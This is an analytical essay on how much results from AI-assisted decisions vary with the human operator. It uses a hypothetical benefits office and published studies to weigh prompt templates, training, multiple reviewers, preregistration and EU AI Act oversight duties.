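A template fixes the wording of the request, and locked settings fix the rest of the configuration. Both can reduce the level and pattern differences that arise before anyone judges an answer. They would remove Ames's instruction about missing documents, but Farah would still distrust irregular income. When Brandt, Castillo and Farah judged one another's outputs, judging produced slightly more spread than prompting, so a template alone probably wouldn't cut the operator variance from 40 to 10.

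Sampling variation can also remain. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries, and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. Only three of the 31 studies in the review fully reported settings such as temperature, so a hospital often couldn't copy a successful set-up exactly. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends that laboratories standardise and document the prompt and settings.

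In *Structured prompting as reusable clinical tools*, Husum and Hügle (2026) propose that clinicians replace improvised questions with "skills", which are prompts with version numbers, fixed reasoning steps and required checks. In their example, Claude simulates three to six specialists who challenge one another's diagnoses, then checks for commonly missed diseases such as tuberculosis. The skill is in its twelfth version, and failures on published cases prompted many of the revisions. *An Organized Approach to Using Large Language Models for Medical Information* proposes another standard structure and illustrates it with three patient cases.

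These proposals lack comparative tests. Husum and Hügle say they have not formally evaluated the benefits, and neither paper measures whether clinicians who share a template differ less from one another than clinicians who don't. Husum and Hügle also warn that structured, authoritative-looking output may make clinicians trust it too much.

When they tested the skill on several model configurations, none reliably gave children's drug doses by weight. The fault was in the skill, so all its users would have shared the error. But one revision could address it for everybody, which is much easier than correcting 20 clinicians' private habits.

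*Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* (Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a comparative test. Ten experienced oncologists, eight residents and eight medical students used a template to write prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to extract seven facts about lung cancer from Italian hospital records. After seeing the results, they added worked examples to their prompts. Agreement rose significantly among the students and fell slightly among the experienced oncologists, though the fall could be due to chance.

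Everyone had the template in both rounds, so the study tests the examples rather than the template. The students may also have improved because they had seen the first results. Adding examples doesn't always make answers more accurate. In a separate part of the study, generic examples lowered Llama's accuracy on one measure of the tumour's size and spread from 47% to 39%.

Many trials of AI assistance give everyone the same prompt, so they can't show how much results vary when people write their own. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial of this kind, warns that its standard prompt may overstate performance compared with the more varied prompts people write in practice.

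How much a template improves accuracy depends on the model. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* tested five models on medical exam questions. Engineered prompts improved GPT-3.5's scores by 10.6% and GPT-4's by 3.2%, but made little difference to the three later models. Jahani and colleagues call templates and fixed training "static complements" because they don't adapt when the model changes. A template's bias could also change with the model, for example from 4 points on this year's chatbot to 7 on next year's.

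### Training people to use the tool

Training acts on level and pattern differences by changing people's habits, so it can affect judging as well as prompting. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested an AI-literacy workshop on students who could accept or replace suggested prompts in a science task. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 79.2% in the control group, and asked follow-up questions more often when they did accept one. These are group averages, though, so the students may have remained just as different from one another.

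Training can also backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a job application letter. An assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model, suggested continuations on request. Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

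People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Their finished letters also contained about 0.67 standard deviations more mistakes. The groups didn't differ clearly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how relevant and well-organised their letters were. Most participants in both groups had noticed the mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that knowing how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much.

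The evidence is fairly weak. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by the better-informed group and 22% of those accepted by the other group. In the main experiment, 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this explained the result, but 48 people are too few to rule it out.

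If the effect is real, uneven training could increase operator variance. In an office where half the staff had seen each video, a gap of 0.67 standard deviations would account for about a tenth of the variance in mistakes.

People trained to use AI still seem vulnerable to errors they all get from the same tool. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, some physicians received error-free advice from a language model and others received advice that contained errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI training, so the comparison doesn't show how untrained physicians would have done.

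### A second caseworker

The office could also let the caseworkers keep their habits and average their scores. Averaging k independent scores divides the variance by k but leaves the bias unchanged. Counting only operator variance, the mean squared errors are:

| Caseworkers averaged | Own prompts (bias 2) | Template (bias 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 26 |
| 2 | 24 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 18.5 |

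The template gives more accurate scores when one or two people score a claim, but with three or more, the average is more accurate if caseworkers write their own prompts. An office that uses panels of three or more may therefore lose accuracy by standardising caseworkers' prompts.

For this to work, each caseworker must run the assistant separately, without seeing the other's score. The main drawback is that using two caseworkers per claim doubles the work. The manager could save time by asking for a second score only when the first is between 45 and 55, which would happen on about a quarter of claims. But this would miss claims whose first score is far enough off to fall outside that range. The cleaner's claim would get a second score if Dube or Farah handled it, but not if Ames did, because Ames's score is 44.

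Pooled judgments can be accurate even when nobody supplies the right answers. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) had 20 people judge which flat was more expensive in each of 1,000 pairs of New York flats. They trained a simple model on the majority's answers, giving more weight to confident votes. Without access to the actual prices, the model put 88.5% of pairs in the right order. But averaging wouldn't have fixed the initial price estimates in the main experiment, because they were systematically too low.

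A second chatbot would be cheaper than a second caseworker, but two chatbots may be more likely than two caseworkers to make the same mistake. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that answers to creativity tests varied less between language models than between people, and the same may be true of decisions on benefit claims.

### Comparing cases with one another

People may find it easier to say which of two claims is stronger than to give each one a score. In the main experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 643 Americans estimated the prices of the same 30 flats and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. The table shows how much closer the estimates moved to the group's average and to the actual price:

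| How people reviewed their estimates | Closer to group average | Closer to actual price |
|---|---|---|
| One flat at a time | No clear change | No clear change |
| Random pairs | No clear change | No clear change |
| Pairs an algorithm chose | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| The same, with a message about the majority's view | $26,000 | $28,000 |
| One flat at a time, with an AI price estimate | $122,000 | $105,000 |

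The algorithm chose pairs that a participant had ranked in the opposite order from how most people would rank them. Telling participants about the majority's view made no clear difference, perhaps because they could guess it. Comparing pairs took longer than reviewing flats one at a time.

AI estimates brought people's answers much closer together than comparisons did, but developers need known prices to build such a tool. The tool also has to be accurate. In a pilot on predicting crime, where the algorithm was right only 58% of the time, its advice raised agreement on some cases and lowered it on others. Agreement typically fell when people had started with the right answer and the advice led them to change it.

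The comparison method mainly addresses pattern differences. An algorithm that looks for unusual orderings wouldn't detect Ames's harshness, but it would detect that Farah puts a salaried clerk well above the cleaner. It might also prompt Castillo to reconsider a score based on real knowledge of the cleaner's employer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that methods like theirs can push people towards the majority and silence minority views. The participants were members of the public, and professionals might have less room to improve.

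The timing of advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. If caseworkers enter their own score before they see the assistant's, their errors stay more independent, which makes averaging more useful. But they may then ignore the assistant when it is right.

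### Choosing the prompt before the model exists

A shared template gives its author a lot of influence. A manager who wants to save money could try 20 versions on old claims and choose the one that led to the fewest payouts. All six caseworkers would then use it. Researchers can similarly keep changing a prompt until a model's labels support their hypothesis.

Scientists in other fields guard against this by preregistering, or publicly recording their plan before they collect data. This gives little protection with a model already available, because a researcher can try many prompts in private and register the one that works. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers run the final analysis on a model released after they register their plan. Researchers develop the method on current models, then register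 the prompts, settings, statistical tests, rules for discarding invalid answers, and which future models would qualify. They must use the first qualifying model released.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers assumed people had written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries to judge whether people ate less on the second day, which they did in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a false result when a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day for at least 53% of pairs.

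When a configuration produced a false result on one model, it usually did not produce one on the next (17 of 23 cases, or 74%, for the reviews and 32 of 44, or 73%, for the diaries). Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the first eligible new model, Grok 4.20. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data survived the change of model about as often as they survived a second measurement with the same model.

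These percentages partly reflect how rarely any configuration reached the threshold. In the diary task, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration did so. Among configurations that had just succeeded on one model, 27% succeeded on the next, so choosing a successful configuration gave researchers almost no advantage. For the reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so part of the advantage carried over to the next model. As the 24% also shows, an honest researcher who preregisters can still get a false result from a small sample. Random guessing would choose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time.

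The median wait for a new model from the four companies in the study was only about ten days. Waiting for a newer model and tuning on it wouldn't have worked, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave a false result with at least one configuration.

The benefits office could use its supplier's next update in the same way. The manager would record the template, the test claims and the largest acceptable bias in advance, then run the test once on the new version. This would also show whether the template still works after an update. A manager could secretly register ten templates and report only the best result, which is a weakness of all preregistration. Some registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or by eventually making every registration public.

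## Whether operator variance is an oversight risk

Templates, training and second opinions all take resources, so the manager has to decide whether the spread among the caseworkers is dangerous enough to justify them. That depends on how the spread affects oversight, meaning people's ability to notice and correct a system's errors. If the assistant misreads a payslip, for example, a caseworker has to catch the mistake before the cleaner loses her payment.

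*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a task. Its criterion for good oversight is how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and it warns that overseers can add errors of their own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, drawn from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which a drunk or exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. All six caseworkers have the same power to override the assistant, but Castillo knows more than the others about the cleaner's employer, and Dube is less careful late on a Friday.

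### A lottery for the claimant

The cleaner's payment depends on who opens her file, and nothing about her claim justifies that. Even if the office's decisions are right on average, that doesn't help her, because wrongly paying one person doesn't make up for wrongly refusing another.

But some of this variation is legitimate. Castillo paid the claim because of something that wasn't in the file. Rules about hardship often leave room for judgment because nobody can list every circumstance in advance. A caseworker who may never depart from the score can't oversee it. Among the bail judges, the better ones overrode the algorithm about as often as the others but seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. A manager who treated every override as a fault would suppress the corrections that oversight is meant to provide.

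This is a good defence of Castillo's reason, but not of the variation between caseworkers. If Castillo's knowledge is sound, the cleaner should benefit from it whoever handles her claim. The office can ask caseworkers to write down why they overrode a score and then show the reason to a colleague. If the colleague changes their mind, the disagreement came from private knowledge, which the office can now share. If the colleague still disagrees, the two have different standards, and the office must either choose one or accept that the outcome depends on who handles the claim.

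### Three psychiatrists and four chatbots

Experts can have different standards even after they discuss them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scale and discussing their disagreements, then scored eight aspects of each response from 1 to 5. AI developers use expert ratings like these to train models and test whether they are safe. The psychiatrists all read the same responses, so the study covers only how people judge an output.

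The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.27, and the correlations for separate aspects ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure only to 0.53. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so these figures also reflect any inconsistency within each psychiatrist's own ratings.

Disagreement was worst where a bad response could do the most harm. The table shows how far the ratings typically lay from their average, for five of the ten risks:

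| Risk in the chatbot's response | Average deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.60 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.60 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.57 |
| Encouraging avoidance in anxious people | 0.49 |
| Punishing behaviour related to ADHD | 0.46 |

The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed considerably about everything.

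The four chatbots may have given similar responses, which would also lower the correlation. But the individual ratings show that psychiatrists A and C did disagree about whether responses made the chatbot's limits clear. A's ratings for this averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1. Of the 170 responses that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. In interviews, C wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

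Suppose a company releases a chatbot only if its responses average at least 3 on this aspect. The average response would pass with A and fail with C, and a company that hired only one of them would not learn that the other disagreed. Jafari and colleagues also object to averaging experts' ratings, because the average may match no expert's judgment. They recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

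None of these psychiatrists was careless, so this is a strong case for legitimate variation. Still, whether a chatbot must say that it isn't a professional is a policy question, and the company should answer it openly rather than leave it to whichever psychiatrist was available. Three people are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

### Tests with a few careful people

A similar problem arises when a supplier tests a tool with a handful of users. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. About 74% of the agents relied primarily on human evaluation. Such an evaluation measures the agent together with the people who checked it.

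If one overseer in ten is weak, a test with three randomly chosen overseers has a 73% chance of including no weak ones. With 15 overseers the chance is still 21%. Suppliers may also prefer experienced or enthusiastic testers, which makes the test even less likely to include weak overseers.

Overseers also use different methods. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that OpenAI's o4-mini had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for points the AI was likely to award wrongly, focused on borderline grades, or picked the tests that were easiest to grade. People using different methods would probably catch different errors, even if they caught the same number.

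A sceptic could reply that the real problem is a bad tool or a general lack of skill, not the differences between overseers, and there is good evidence for this view. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed the defect when it made the automatic checks fail, but when the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

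Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

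How many errors caseworkers catch matters more than how much they differ from one another. If six caseworkers each caught 60% of errors, operator variance would be zero, but oversight would be worse than in an office where they caught between 81% and 99%. However, an average doesn't show whether everyone is missing errors or only a few people are. The manager can find out by planting known errors in old claims and recording who catches which. If everyone misses the same errors, the tool or the procedure needs fixing, whereas if only two people miss most of them, those two need help.

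### What a 90% average hides

Suppose the assistant misreads the cleaner's payslip. Her caseworker could catch the error when the claim arrives, before the decision or at a later review. If every caseworker catches 90% of errors at each check, and the checks are independent, the share of errors that get past all three checks is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half the caseworkers catch 99% of errors and the other half catch 81%. The average is still 90%. But if the same person does all three checks, the share that gets through is

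(0.01³ + 0.19³) / 2 = 0.34%

This is more than three times as high, and the weaker half of caseworkers account for nearly all the missed errors. The chance that an error survives all three checks is about one in a million for a claimant with a strong caseworker and about one in 146 for a claimant with a weak one.

The increase depends on the variance. If people's miss rates have a mean of μ and a variance of σ², two checks by the same person miss μ² + σ² of errors on average, while two checks by separately drawn people miss μ². Here μ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.0081, so two checks miss 1.81% of errors with the same person and 1% with separately drawn people.

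| Checks | Everyone catches 90% | Half catch 99%, half 81%: same person each time | Half catch 99%, half 81%: new draw each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 0.1% |

With one check, the spread among overseers affects whose claims contain the missed errors, but not how many errors get through. With three checks, drawing a new overseer for each one removes the whole penalty from that spread. In an office with three strong caseworkers and three weak ones, the manager can do even better by requiring three different people. Only 0.05% of errors then get through, because the same weak person can't be drawn twice.

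Another argument for having different kinds of overseers is that they are less likely to share a blind spot. Even if only one overseer reviews each claim, variety keeps one person's blind spot from affecting the whole caseload. But it doesn't protect the cleaner if her caseworker has that blind spot. Protecting her requires more than one person to review her claim.

### Errors that everyone misses

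Even several overseers may not be enough, because their mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose nobody can spot 5% of the assistant's errors, and each overseer catches 94.7% of the rest. Each overseer then catches 90% of all errors, so operator variance is zero, which looks reassuring. Yet three overseers checking separately would together miss about 5% of errors, 50 times the 0.1% they would miss if their mistakes were independent.

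In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings, and individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five people would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, so the raters probably made many of the same mistakes.

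AI assistance can make people's mistakes more alike. Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker and showed different groups of raters different parts of its work. The results below are for the 280 sentences about which it was least confident:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
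| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

People who saw both the AI's verdict and its reasoning relied on the AI too much. If two caseworkers see the same persuasive but wrong explanation, the second is less likely to catch what the first missed. Quoted evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. Perhaps the evidence was often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

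The effects changed as people gained experience. In a later round with more practised raters from the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the full display, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were without assistance. A display that a supplier has tested only on beginners could therefore make an experienced team less accurate. It might also help one caseworker and mislead another in the same office, though the study reports group averages, not how much individual raters differed.

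### When nobody recorded the prompt

Suppose Ames refuses the cleaner's claim and the cleaner appeals. The file contains a score of 44 and a refusal. Without Ames's system prompt, nobody can tell whether the assistant misjudged the evidence, the instruction about missing documents lowered the score, or the same prompt would have returned 52 on another day. The first explanation suggests a fault by the supplier, the second a fault by Ames or the manager who allowed private settings, and the third a fault in a process that relies on a single run.

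It would help to keep the kind of auditable record that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes, which traces the source data through the model's output to the decision and its effects. If all caseworkers used one locked prompt, the office could keep a single copy of it, but when they write their own, it needs to keep the prompt used for each claim.

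Records can also protect the caseworker. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no real way to prevent. A log might show that Ames had two minutes per claim, or that the manager had approved the instruction.

### What the law asks

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to these problems. Eduverse's copy of the text, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, shows that the Act uses "operator" for the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. An office that uses a chatbot is a "deployer", and the Act has no special term for the caseworker using it.

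| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suppliers and deployers must support the development of their staff's AI literacy | Now |
| 14 | People must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override its output and stop it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems must choose competent, trained overseers, give them authority and support, and keep logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

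The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened Article 4, under which organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of AI literacy. An office could therefore comply by running a course that did not reduce the difference between Ames and Castillo.

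None of the three articles requires anyone to measure how much overseers differ. The closest is a rule in the European Commission's official online text of *Article 14*. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Laws on policing, migration, border control and asylum can waive this where it would be disproportionate. If each person independently catches 90% of false matches, the second check cuts the share missed from 10% to 1%. The rule doesn't require the deployer to count how often the two people disagree, though this would be easy to do.

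The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers some freedom to organise oversight, so they could measure the variance voluntarily. They must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Depending on the software, those logs may not include each caseworker's prompts, and some appeals may take longer than six months.

An office still has these duties when a person makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also announce further guidelines on the duties. The further guidelines could recommend measuring operator variance without any change to the law.

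The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors in medical devices comes closer to an operator study. It recommends that manufacturers watch representative users perform critical tasks, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, and investigate the causes of any errors. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't call for measuring how much of the variation in results comes from the user. But if 15 people all handled the same cases, that would be enough for a rough estimate of the variance between them, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.5 times the estimate.

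### A limit based on decisions

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA guidance sets a limit on operator variance, and the cut-offs factories use for gauges aren't based on harm to claimants or patients. A more meaningful measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a different operator would have reached a different decision. In the benefits office it is about 23%.

Only part of that comes from changing the person. Based on the office's variance components, a caseworker who handled the same claim twice would reverse their own decision about 13% of the time. Switching to a different caseworker therefore adds about ten percentage points. The manager should report both numbers, because training and templates can do little to prevent reversals caused by the chatbot's sampling.

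The flip rate also puts a lower limit on the number of mistakes. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no decision that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error rate must therefore be at least half the flip rate:

error rate ≥ flip rate / 2

With a flip rate of 23%, at least 11.5% of the office's decisions are wrong. If the office can tolerate errors on 5% of claims, any flip rate above 10% means it has exceeded that limit, even if nobody knows which decisions were wrong. The formula doesn't apply to claims on which the rules allow either decision, so the office would have to count those separately.

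A low flip rate proves much less, because caseworkers who all copy the assistant agree with each other even when it is wrong. The office therefore also needs a minimum detection rate for planted errors, applied to each caseworker rather than to the average.

Both limits should depend on the stakes. A hospital might accept frequent disagreement about when to schedule a routine scan, but very little about whether a scan shows a brain haemorrhage. Because the flip rate also depends on the mix of cases, the manager should use a fixed set of test claims and report the results for claims near the threshold separately.

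The measurements don't require many cases. If two randomly chosen caseworkers independently decide each of 200 claims, the margin of error for a flip rate of 23% is about six percentage points, as long as the result only has to describe the current staff. Finding weak overseers takes even fewer. Out of 50 planted errors, a caseworker who catches 99% will usually miss none or one, while one who catches 81% will miss about nine or ten.
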